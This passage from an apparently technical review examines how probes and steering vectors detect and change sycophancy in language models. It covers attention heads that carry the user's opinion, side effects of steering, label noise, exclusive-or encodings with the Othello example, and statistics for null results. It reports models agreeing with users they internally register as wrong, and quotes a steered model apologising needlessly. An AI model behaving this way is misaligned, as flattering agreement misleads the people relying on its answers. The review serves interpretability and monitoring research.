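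With the selected heads, Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 right answers, compared with 35 of 86, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for Llama is much stronger. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 right answers without steering, 38 of 89 with random directions in the heads, and 21 of 84 with the probe directions. The researchers chose the number of heads and the steering strength by a grid search, which may have enlarged the effect if the search used the same questions.

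The steered replies also show that a model can apologise without changing its answer. In one example, the steered Gemma still writes "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies," and then repeats its original, correct answer.

### When steering fails because of the method

The model may still use the information in the residual stream, even though steering there had a weak effect. Genadi and colleagues steered with logistic-regression weights, and a direction that detects a behavior well can still be a poor way to change it.

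In the earlier example, the two entries are s + t and t, where t depends on the topic, and the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering with the probe's weights therefore raises the first entry and lowers the second by the same amount, although only the first differs on average between sycophantic and other replies. Half of the intervention changes an entry that normally reflects only the topic.

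Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They added a term λI to the covariance-corrected mean difference described earlier:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a large λ gives nearly the plain mean difference.

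The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. For a fair comparison of steering, each direction's strength was adjusted until it changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe then had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two often steered better than either.

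Vennemeyer and colleagues did change sycophancy by steering the residual stream with mean differences, so Genadi's result may depend on the choice of direction. But in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), none of seven ways of choosing a direction to improve a model's task success had a consistent effect on held-out questions, though the tests were small. The seven included the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters.

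### When steering succeeds through side effects

Very strong steering can also damage a model's output so badly that an apparent drop in sycophancy means little. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports such damage in Qwen at the largest strengths tested and avoids it by choosing the strength on separate tuning data.

A steered model can also remain fluent but become generally disagreeable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, the user thought the Earth was flat in one conversation and round in another. On seven topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. The steering direction was the average hidden state before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones.

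Steering reduced agreement on those seven topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting level. A test using only false claims, such as the flat Earth, would have missed this side effect because the model hardly ever agreed with them even without steering.

Buchan also found that the hidden states for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different subspaces, although the steering direction was equally present in both. He suggests from this that a representation may be readable from hidden states without being writable through them. However, he computed the direction by comparing agreement with disagreement, so there was little reason to expect it to affect only sycophantic agreement. A direction computed by comparing sycophantic with genuine agreement would test his suggestion better.

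### Heads that respond to the user's error

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey tests whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the user's error or detects it and agrees anyway. In his prompts, a user answers a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The probe's labels record whether the user was wrong. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe separated false from true statements that involved no user with an AUROC of 0.83, so it had probably learned something close to whether a claim is true.

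Pandey then ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between users who were wrong and users who were right, and again by how much it differed between false and true statements. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 in each ranking had 13 heads in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Silencing these 13 heads raised the model's rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

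As a control, he silenced other heads with equally large output weights. This shifted the model's log-odds by 0.61, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads. This is good evidence that the shared heads affect the reply and normally help Gemma resist a mistaken user.

The paper doesn't report how often the model agrees with users who are right once these heads are silenced. That measurement would show whether the model just answers yes more often. Such a shift is plausible because the direction these heads write promotes words such as "none" and "neither" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. The paper also describes no check that the model can tell which statements are true. Guessing would give 50% on true-or-false statements, so with an accuracy of 69%, some of the original 28% may be wrong guesses rather than sycophancy.

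The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong user, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points instead of raising it. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with their averages had no detectable effect, although removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the lack of effect to other components that can perform the same function.

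### What "know" means here

Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. But the silencing experiment mainly concerns cases in which Gemma agreed with the user only after the heads were silenced. In the 28% of cases where it already agreed before silencing, the error signal may have been weak or absent.

His layer-by-layer measurements don't settle this either. In Gemma, layers favoured the right answer more strongly in resisting cases than in sycophantic ones, and this gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 before falling to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. But the large gap at layer 19 means that the model already favoured the right answer much less in the sycophantic cases. Evidence of an override would be a preference for the right answer in the sycophantic cases themselves that later layers reversed.

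His training experiment is more informative. He trained two models on 1,000 pairs of replies, rewarding them for correcting wrong users and agreeing with right ones. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC for transfer from user errors to false statements barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes are within the 0.05 margin he had set in advance. The Gemma test used an earlier layer than the one that gave 0.83. Training on randomly assigned preferences changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

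Both before and after training, the models therefore encoded whether a claim was false, even though their tendency to agree changed a great deal. This supports the view that registering an error and acting on it are partly separate. It also means this probe's AUROC can't be used to judge how sycophantic a model is.

Pandey uses "lying" only for a linear signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent. "Know" has to be read the same way, so a model knows that the user is wrong if its hidden states distinguish wrong claims from right ones. That distinction does not show that the model considered the correct answer and chose to withhold it.

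### The user's opinion arrives before the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Chen, Ying and colleagues, gives a different account of what happens when a model gives way. They used four-choice science questions that the model answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. They then ran the prompt containing the opinion and replaced some of its activations with those from the plain prompt. With Δ for the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the user's answer, the effect of a replacement is

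recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

A value of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, which changed the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token's residual stream began to restore the answer around layer 12 when the prompt contained an opinion, but only from layer 17 when the letters had been swapped. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer.

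A few early attention heads carry the opinion. Patching the four most influential ones reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Silencing a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. Patching is more selective than silencing because it replaces only what the opinion changed, while silencing removes the head's entire output.

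Pandey's Gemma instead became more sycophantic when he silenced heads. Both results can be true because the two studies selected different kinds of head. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which favours heads that respond to truth, and silencing these can remove a reason to disagree. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Their method favours heads that carry the user's opinion, so silencing them can remove the pressure to agree.

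Accounts differ on how a sycophantic answer comes about. If the model first retrieved the right answer and then overrode it, the right answer should become likely at some layer before the user's answer overtakes it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities of both answers stayed near the chance level of 25% through layer 16, and then the user's answer became more likely. This suggests that the user's opinion biases which answer the model retrieves rather than overriding one already retrieved, although the method can miss an answer stored in a form that doesn't yet favour any output token.

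The "are you sure?" challenge seems to work differently from a stated opinion. Only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same for both, compared with 8 of 10 when the researchers changed only the format or wording of the opinion. Several of the heads specific to the challenge encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This is closer to overriding a known answer, although the model had already written that answer earlier in the conversation.

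## Why a probe can fail when the information is present

A weak AUROC can mean that a model's hidden states contain no information about sycophancy, but several other problems can produce the same result. Most of these problems also show up elsewhere in the data.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token or layer | AUROC climbs towards a peak at another token or layer | Probe a grid of tokens and layers |
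| Component not probed | Patching, steering or a text classifier finds a signal where the probe finds none | Probe the residual stream and each component's output |
| Noisy labels | AUROC levels off below 1, and the probe's worst errors look mislabelled | Have several people relabel part of the test set |
| Behaviour not yet settled | Repeated replies to the same prompt differ | Compute the highest AUROC the prompts allow |
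| Too few examples | Training AUROC is near 1, and test AUROC still rises with more data | Train on growing shares of the data |
| Penalty too strong | Training AUROC is low too | Choose a weaker penalty by cross-validation |
| Mixed kinds of sycophancy | AUROC is above 0.5 for one kind and below it for another | Train a separate probe for each kind |
| Shifted test data | AUROC is high on held-out training data and low on new data | Train a reference probe on the new data |
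| Non-linear encoding | Linear probes succeed within subsets but fail on the whole | Change the labels, or try a small non-linear probe |

### Looking in the wrong place

A hidden state contains only the information that has reached that token by that layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows how abruptly this can change in the small Othello model mentioned earlier, in which each token is a move. A linear probe for whether a square was empty had an accuracy of 76.8% on the vectors entering the first layer and 98.9% just after that layer's attention step. The vector entering the layer encodes only the latest move, and the attention heads add the earlier ones. The probe needs those earlier moves because a square is empty only if no move so far has been played there.

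The choice of token matters for the same reason, as with the templated arithmetic replies that differ only from the answer onwards.

The best layer also differs between models. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of three models to tell true answers from false ones. On natural-language data the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Always probing the middle layer would work well for Llama and Mistral but underestimate the signal in Qwen.

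A probe on a single component can also miss information held elsewhere in the model. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, only a small group of heads in the middle layers supported accurate probes, although a probe on the whole residual stream was nearly perfect. Probes on a few randomly chosen heads would probably have missed the information. Information may also lie outside the residual stream, which is how *Sycophantic Anchors* explains its weak probes in the hybrid model Falcon.

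Even within one hidden state, a signal can be spread across so many entries that no single entry shows it clearly. O'Brien and colleagues found that the weights of their sycophancy probes on raw hidden states in Gemma-2 clustered near zero, with no large outliers. Small differences can still add up. If each of 4,096 independent entries differs between the classes by 0.04 standard deviations, one entry alone has an AUROC of 0.51. The class averages of their sum differ by √4,096 × 0.04 = 2.56 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

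### Labels that no probe could predict

Random labelling errors put a ceiling on AUROC. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, three kinds of pair contribute to the measured value. In a share (1 − e)² of pairs both labels are right, and the probe earns its true AUROC, A. In a share e² both are wrong, and it earns 1 − A. In the remaining pairs both examples really belong to the same class, so it earns one half on average. Together these give

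measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

With 12% of labels wrong, a perfect probe would get 0.88, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would get 0.73.

The probes in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, even though the human annotator disagreed with 12% of GPT-5's labels. Sampling error may explain part of this mismatch. For the rest, either the annotator was wrong in many of these disagreements, or GPT-5's mistakes followed a pattern that the probes learned. Systematic labelling errors can raise a probe's AUROC, although random ones lower it.

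Random label errors do less harm in the training data than in the test set. They multiply the difference between the class averages by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, but leave its direction unchanged, so a mean-difference probe trained on plenty of examples performs almost as well. A researcher who can relabel only some examples should start with the test set. Dropping the examples on which people disagree only partly solves the problem, because those are often the hardest ones.

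The ceiling described earlier, for probes that read a hidden state before the model samples its reply, can be calculated for any set of prompts. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives way on prompt i,

ceiling = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / [Σᵢ pᵢ × Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)]

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is greater than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. For three prompts on which the model gives way 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the ceiling is 0.86. If the rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, it is 0.59. A probe with an AUROC of 0.59 would then be flawless.

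Researchers can estimate this ceiling by drawing many replies per prompt and using each prompt's sycophancy rate as its score. If the same replies supply both the rates and the labels, the estimate is too high, because chance differences between similar prompts are treated as real. With 20 replies per prompt, researchers can compute the rate from ten and use the other ten as labels, which makes the estimate slightly too low.

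The end-of-prompt results in *Sycophantic Anchors* were probably weak partly because it was not yet settled whether the model would adopt the user's answer. A monitor might get a better reading soon after the reasoning begins, since in the study's Llama model, the sentences that committed the model to the user's answer were most common 5 to 15% of the way through.

### Too few examples or too strong a penalty

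With few examples, accidental differences between the classes can swamp the real one. For a mean-difference probe with n examples per class and d independent entries of equal variance, the distance between the class averages on new data is about

D / √(1 + 2d / (nD²))

where D is the distance that the ideal direction would give. In the example with 4,096 entries and D = 2.56, the expected AUROC is 0.57 with 12 examples per class, 0.69 with 100, 0.89 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000. The information is the same in every case. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, so they usually need fewer examples than this. Still, Nanda and colleagues report that their Othello probes converged only after around 100,000 training examples, far more than any sycophancy dataset discussed so far provides.

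Too strong a penalty harms a probe in a different way, by pushing logistic regression towards the mean difference. In the earlier example with the entries s + t and t, if t has a standard deviation of 5, the mean difference gives an AUROC of only 0.61, while a lightly penalised probe can reach 1. More data would not help the heavily penalised probe, and its AUROC would be just as low on its training examples.

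### A signal that plots miss

Researchers sometimes look for a representation by plotting hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis. This method doesn't use the labels, so sycophantic and other replies can overlap in the plot even if the model distinguishes them along a direction with less variation.

A probe can work well even when the direction that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic conversations carries little of the variance, as in Gemma-3-12B. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread. In Gemma's final layer, this direction carried 0.1% of the variance of the hidden states. After it was removed, the direction with the most remaining variance carried 46.6%.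 The standard deviation along the second direction is about 22 times as large, so a plot made without the labels would show mostly variation that has little to do with sycophancy. Yet Gemma's probes had AUROCs of 0.98 on held-out factual conversations and 0.93 on held-out opinion conversations.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the separating direction accounted for 84.7% of the variance, but Llama's probes were no better than Gemma's, at 0.91 and 0.92. The amount of variance along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can read it.

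The 0.1% figure is rough. Along the plotted direction, Gemma's class averages were 9.4 within-class standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of almost 1. The held-out results were lower, so the direction probably also fitted chance patterns in the sample.

A probe can easily miss a low-variance signal. To save computation, researchers may train the probe on only the largest principal components, which can discard the signal entirely. A strong penalty on the probe's weights also makes the signal harder to use, because the probe needs large weights to read it.

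### Signals that cancel

Pooling several kinds of sycophancy can hide a signal that is clear in each. For example, a hidden-state entry might be 1 for sycophantic replies about facts and −1 for non-sycophantic ones, with the signs reversed for opinions. If half the replies in each class are about facts and half are about opinions, the entry averages 0 in both classes. Its AUROC is 1 on facts, 0 on opinions and 0.5 overall.

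Information about whether a conversation is factual or opinion-based would not help the probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, linear probes could distinguish the two kinds almost perfectly. But a linear probe can use that information only to add a constant to every score of one kind, so it cannot reverse the order of the scores within that kind.

Llama's two directions were nearly perpendicular, so a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy transferred poorly to the other, but a probe trained on both still worked. The directions would cancel completely only if they were opposite. Complete cancellation is rarer, but it can also happen within a single kind of sycophancy if the label depends on a combination of features.

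### Two features and an exclusive-or

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first, a, is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. The second, u, is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe scores each example as w₁a + w₂u.

| Exchange | a | u | Sycophantic | Reply is true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | w₁ + w₂ |
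| Genuine agreement | 1 | 0 | No | Yes | w₁ |
| Correction | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | w₂ |
| Mistaken disagreement | 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |

With both weights set to 1, sycophantic agreement scores 2 and the other three kinds of exchange score 1, 1 and 0. If there are 100 examples of each kind, the probe scores the sycophantic example higher in all 100 × 300 = 30,000 pairs of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic example. Its AUROC is 1, although neither entry is a feature for sycophancy.

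Now let the same hidden states be used to predict whether the reply is true. The reply is true when exactly one of a and u is 1, a relation called exclusive-or, or XOR. There are 200 true and 200 false replies, which form 40,000 pairs in four groups of 10,000:

| True reply | False reply | Ranked correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement, w₁ | Mistaken disagreement, 0 | w₁ > 0 |
| Correction, w₂ | Sycophantic agreement, w₁ + w₂ | w₁ < 0 |
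| Correction, w₂ | Mistaken disagreement, 0 | w₂ > 0 |
| Genuine agreement, w₁ | Sycophantic agreement, w₁ + w₂ | w₂ < 0 |

Whatever the sign of w₁, the probe ranks exactly one of the top two groups correctly, and the same is true of w₂ and the bottom two. If a weight is 0, both of its groups tie and get half points. Every linear probe therefore scores 20,000 of 40,000 points, an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Adding random noise to the hidden states doesn't change this on average, as long as the noise has the same distribution in all four cells.

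The hidden states still determine perfectly whether each reply is true. When replies that agree with the user are tested separately from replies that disagree, u alone separates true from false equally well in both groups. True replies have lower values of u than false ones in the agreeing group and higher values in the disagreeing group.

Measuring accuracy instead of AUROC, or leaving one cell out of the dataset, can hide the problem. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a probe that labels every higher score true is right about three of the four cells, so its accuracy is 75% even though its AUROC is 0.5. If the dataset has no mistaken disagreements, the only false replies are sycophantic agreements, which a linear probe can detect perfectly. The probe would then appear to detect truth, but it would fail once the dataset included mistaken disagreements.

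### When the model computes the exclusive-or itself

A later layer may combine the two features and store the result along a separate direction, which a linear probe can then read. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that rescaling alone can make a distinction linearly readable. In its simplified transformer, no linear classifier can separate true from false statements in the raw output, whatever the parameters. Dividing each vector by its length makes them separable, under a mild condition on the parameters, because the vectors for true and false statements differ in length.

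The two-feature example shows how this works if a and u are coded as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and the hidden state is (a + u, 1). The false replies are at (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and both kinds of true reply are at (0, 1). No weighted sum of the two entries ranks the true replies above both kinds of false reply. Dividing each hidden state by its length moves the false replies to (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45) and leaves the true ones at (0, 1), so the second entry alone now separates them.

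Attention and MLP layers in a transformer receive the residual stream after this kind of rescaling, so a probe trained on the rescaled vectors may succeed where one trained on the raw residual stream fails.

Exclusive-ors that the model does compute can cause trouble on shifted data. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Marks that models often contain linearly readable exclusive-ors of their features. Let a be 1 for sycophantic replies and b be 1 if the user gives an argument. If no user gives an argument in the training data, a and a XOR b always have the same value, and a probe may rely equally on both:

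score = a + (a XOR b)

On new data in which every user argues, sycophantic replies score 1 + 0 and the others score 0 + 1, so all the scores tie and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. A search for correlated shortcuts in the training data would have missed this problem, because the presence of an argument never varied there and so had no correlation with sycophancy.

In practice, probes often transfer better than that, and *Compressed Computation* offers a partial explanation. In its toy network, the weights needed to read the exclusive-or have a sum of squares about 5.8 times that of the weights for a basic feature. The usual penalty limits this sum, so a penalised probe will tend to favour the basic feature. Training data that vary in whether users argue would remove the ambiguity.

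### The Othello board

The best-known case of a misleading probe failure comes from the same Othello network. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on only the move lists from 20 million random games. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

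To find out whether the network tracked the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The non-linear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes hardly did better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

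About 53% of squares were empty, and a linear probe can easily tell whether a square is occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would have an error rate of about 23.5%. The linear probes' error rate was only slightly lower, so they had learned very little about colour.

Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe and changed the labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. They therefore labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. Their linear probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for one with black and white labels.

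The old black and white labels turned the task into an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. The direction for "black" therefore reverses after every move, and over a whole game the odd and even moves cancel out. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports the same signs as in the two-feature example. A linear probe for black and white worked almost perfectly when trained only on odd moves or only on even moves, and it transferred reasonably well to the other half if its output was reversed.

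Nanda found the pattern by examining single neurons. One in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. Before this result, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing the board from linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

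Steering confirmed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. Nanda and colleagues tried to flip a disc in the network's internal board and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the probe's direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the original, more complicated method based on the non-linear probe.

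In a sycophancy dataset, the user might assert a claim in some conversations and deny it in others. If the model represents whether the reply sides with the user but the label records whether the reply affirms the claim, the label is the exclusive-or of siding with the user and the user's denial. A linear probe would then fail on the whole dataset but succeed on the assertions or the denials alone.

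### How often non-linear probes help

Linear probes can fail badly, as they did on Othello, but that result doesn't show that they usually do. Aiersilan compared linear probes with small neural networks on four datasets of true and false answers in three models. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve comparisons, and by at most 0.005 in ten of them. The largest gain for the neural network was from 0.915 to 0.925, in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions.

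This is good evidence that a linear probe can read most of the signal, since its AUROC was at least 0.904 everywhere. It is weaker evidence that no non-linear signal remains, because each dataset had at most 400 examples, 70% of them for training. A neural network whose input has about 4,000 entries can learn little beyond the obvious linear pattern from 280 examples.

The same results show why the comparison should use AUROC. On simple synthetic statements, the neural network raised Llama's accuracy from 93.3% to 98.8%, but both probes had an AUROC of 1.00. The linear probe already ranked the examples perfectly, so its lower accuracy came from a worse threshold and is not evidence of non-linear encoding.

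*Sycophantic Anchors* provides a counterexample involving sycophancy. It predicted how strongly a reasoning model favoured the right answer over the user's wrong one, measured by the log-ratio of their probabilities. Replacing linear regression with a small neural network raised the share of variance explained from 0.46 to 0.74 in Llama and from 0.14 to 0.58 in Falcon. Across the four models, the neural network explained 1.6 to 4.1 times as much variance as linear regression.

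Some of the neural network's gain in explained variance may not improve classification. If the log-ratio is an increasing but curved function of a linear score, a neural network can fit the curve and explain more variance without ranking the examples any better. If sentences from the same conversation were in both the training and test data, as they may have been in the study's classification results, the neural network could also gain more than the linear probe from recognising the conversation. Comparing the two models' AUROCs on whole held-out conversations would test both possibilities.

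A survey by Lee and colleagues lists several representations that are clearly not a single direction: circles for days of the week and months, spirals for numbers in addition, and concentric shells for positions in a sequence. A linear probe can separate one half of a circle from the other, but it cannot separate alternating points around the circle or an inner shell from an outer one. The survey lists sycophancy among the features with linear representations, based on studies of Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B. A linear probe is therefore a sensible first choice, and if it fails, it makes sense to check the data and labels before blaming non-linear encoding.

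### Why stronger probes are ambiguous

It might seem safer to use a neural network as the probe from the start. The difficulty, as with a large classifier that works out 18 − 12 for itself, is that the probe may compute the answer. In the two-feature example, two hidden units are enough:

a XOR u = ReLU(a + u) − 2 ReLU(a + u − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe that computes this will detect true replies perfectly. Its success shows that agreement and the user's error are readable, but the model may never have combined them. Nanda suspects that the non-linear Othello probe did the same with the features for "my disc" and "playing white".

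Testing the same probe on an untrained network puts an upper limit on how much of the success can come from the probe itself. The non-linear Othello probe still had an error rate of 25.4% on an untrained network, so it could not reconstruct the board from a scrambled record of the moves. The trained network must have done most of the computation. This control did not show that the probe was combining two linear features, because the untrained network didn't have those features.

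Extra capacity can also make a probe worse. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's to compare the selectivity of linear and neural-network probes for words' dictionary forms and grammatical endings. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the neural networks were mostly about as selective as the linear probes or less so, which is consistent with the neural networks exploiting accidental patterns. Turkish was an exception, especially for dictionary forms, where the neural networks were more selective in several model families.

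A neural network can also outperform a linear read-out because the read-out was not trained. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" at each layer as the accuracy of a small neural network minus that of a linear read-out, and treats a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding. But its linear read-out applies the model's own output weights to the hidden state without training. Information stored along another direction would also produce a large gap, even though a trained linear probe could read it easily. Before attributing a gap to non-linear encoding, researchers should train a linear probe on the same examples as the neural network and tune its penalty as carefully.

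## What it takes to conclude that a representation is absent

A single successful probe can show that sycophancy is linearly decodable from a model's hidden states, but to show that it isn't, researchers would have to rule out every linear probe, including those they never trained. Lee and colleagues call a feature linearly represented at a given place in a model if some set of weights predicts it on a given dataset with an average error of at most a tolerance ε. A failed probe shows only that one set of weights had an error above ε. Whether a feature counts as absent also depends on ε, so two researchers with the same results can disagree because they chose different tolerances.

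### What could be absent

A claim that a representation is absent has to be about information that a particular kind of classifier can read or that the model can use. It can't usefully mean that the hidden states contain no information about the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, however hard the calculation may be. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that replacing each sentence with a unique number would therefore preserve all its mutual information with any property, such as parts of speech. Similarly, if the text of a conversation determines whether the reply is sycophantic, hidden states that differ for every text determine it too.

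A model's behaviour can rule out some claims of absence without a probe. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that if a task requires a property and the model solves the task well, the model must use that property. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, and its reply starts with "Yes" whenever it gives way to the user and "No" whenever it doesn't. The model chooses between these tokens using a weighted sum of its rescaled final hidden state. If a probe on that state fails to predict the choice, it has missed a signal that is present there, although earlier layers may lack it.

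A probe can have a high AUROC even if the model doesn't represent the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement. A probe that detects only agreement gets 0.83 on equal numbers of the four kinds of exchange. A claim that the distinction is absent therefore needs a test on only sycophantic and genuine agreement.

### How much a failed probe counts

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but we learn little about the adult if the child fails. A simple probe's success is therefore good evidence that the model could use the information, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is missing. Lee and colleagues describe a possible example, in which researchers failed to capture the relation between companies and their CEOs with a linear map, although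 the model had learned it well.

Yetman also holds that if all attempted probes fail, we have strong evidence that the representation is absent, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion. Ravichander and colleagues go further in one respect, writing that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one".

These views conflict less than they seem to. Ravichander and colleagues wanted to know whether a network relies on a property to do its task. Their networks encoded verb tense even when it was useless for the task, so finding tense was little evidence that they relied on it. Failing to find it would have been stronger evidence that they didn't, because a network can't rely on information it doesn't have.

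Their set-up also made negative results unusually informative. The networks computed every decision from the sentence vectors that the researchers probed, so any information used in a decision had to be in those vectors. The probe was a small neural network with 200 hidden units, which can read some non-linear encodings. A linear probe on one token of a transformer is a much weaker test, because attention can bring in the missing information from other tokens.

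The disagreement is about how much each additional failed probe strengthens the evidence that a representation is absent. Ten probes trained on the same bad labels may all fail for the same reason, in which case the tenth failure adds almost nothing to the first. Yetman recommends using many different probes, but this helps only if they don't share the same fault.

### The odds after a null result

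With a 5% false-positive rate, a test gives a null result 95% of the time when there is no signal. When there is a signal, it gives a null result with probability 1 − power. A null result therefore multiplies the odds of absence by

0.95 / (1 − power)

A null result multiplies the odds that the representation is absent by 4.75 if the test has a power of 0.8, and by 1.36 if it has a power of 0.3. Someone who started with even odds would then be 83% confident of absence with the more powerful test and 58% with the weaker one.

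Even odds may overstate the probability of absence, since researchers have found signals related to sycophancy in many models. If the odds of absence start at 1 to 4, a null result from a test with a power of 0.8 raises the probability of absence from 20% to only 54%.

Power depends on the size of the signal and the number of examples. The table shows the power of a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the probability that the representation is absent after a null result if presence and absence were equally likely beforehand.

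| True AUROC if the signal exists | Power, 50 per class | Absent, given a null | Power, 500 per class | Absent, given a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14% | 52% | 78% | 81% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A null result with 50 examples per class is good evidence against an AUROC of 0.70 but says almost nothing about one of 0.55.

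The probabilities above 99.9% are too high in practice because they account only for sampling error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the set-up has a fault, such as reading the wrong token, that would hide the signal from every probe. Failed probes, however many there are, can then multiply the odds of absence by at most 1/0.10 = 10, which raises even odds to a 91% probability. Two independent null results at a power of 0.8 would multiply the odds by 4.75² = 22.6 without this risk, but only by about 7 with it. Beyond a certain point, checking the set-up is more useful than training another probe.

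### What an interval excludes

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.54 on 50 examples per class. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the 95% interval is about 0.43 to 0.65. That interval excludes 0.70 for this probe, but 0.60 is quite plausible.

With 500 examples per class, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.58, which excludes 0.60 as well and so rules out a moderate signal. The lower limit before rounding is 0.504, so the larger study has found a weak signal that is significantly above chance (p = 0.03).

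Both intervals describe the probe the researchers trained, and a better probe might score much higher. In the earlier idealised hidden state with 4,096 independent entries, if the best direction had an AUROC of 0.70, a mean-difference probe trained on 100 examples per class would average only about 0.52. Testing that probe on a million replies would give a very narrow interval around 0.52 but wouldn't show that the signal is weak.

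### Choosing the smallest AUROC that matters

Before running the test, researchers need to decide the smallest AUROC that would matter to them. Someone who wants a monitor may not care about anything below 0.80, while someone studying what the model represents may care about 0.55.

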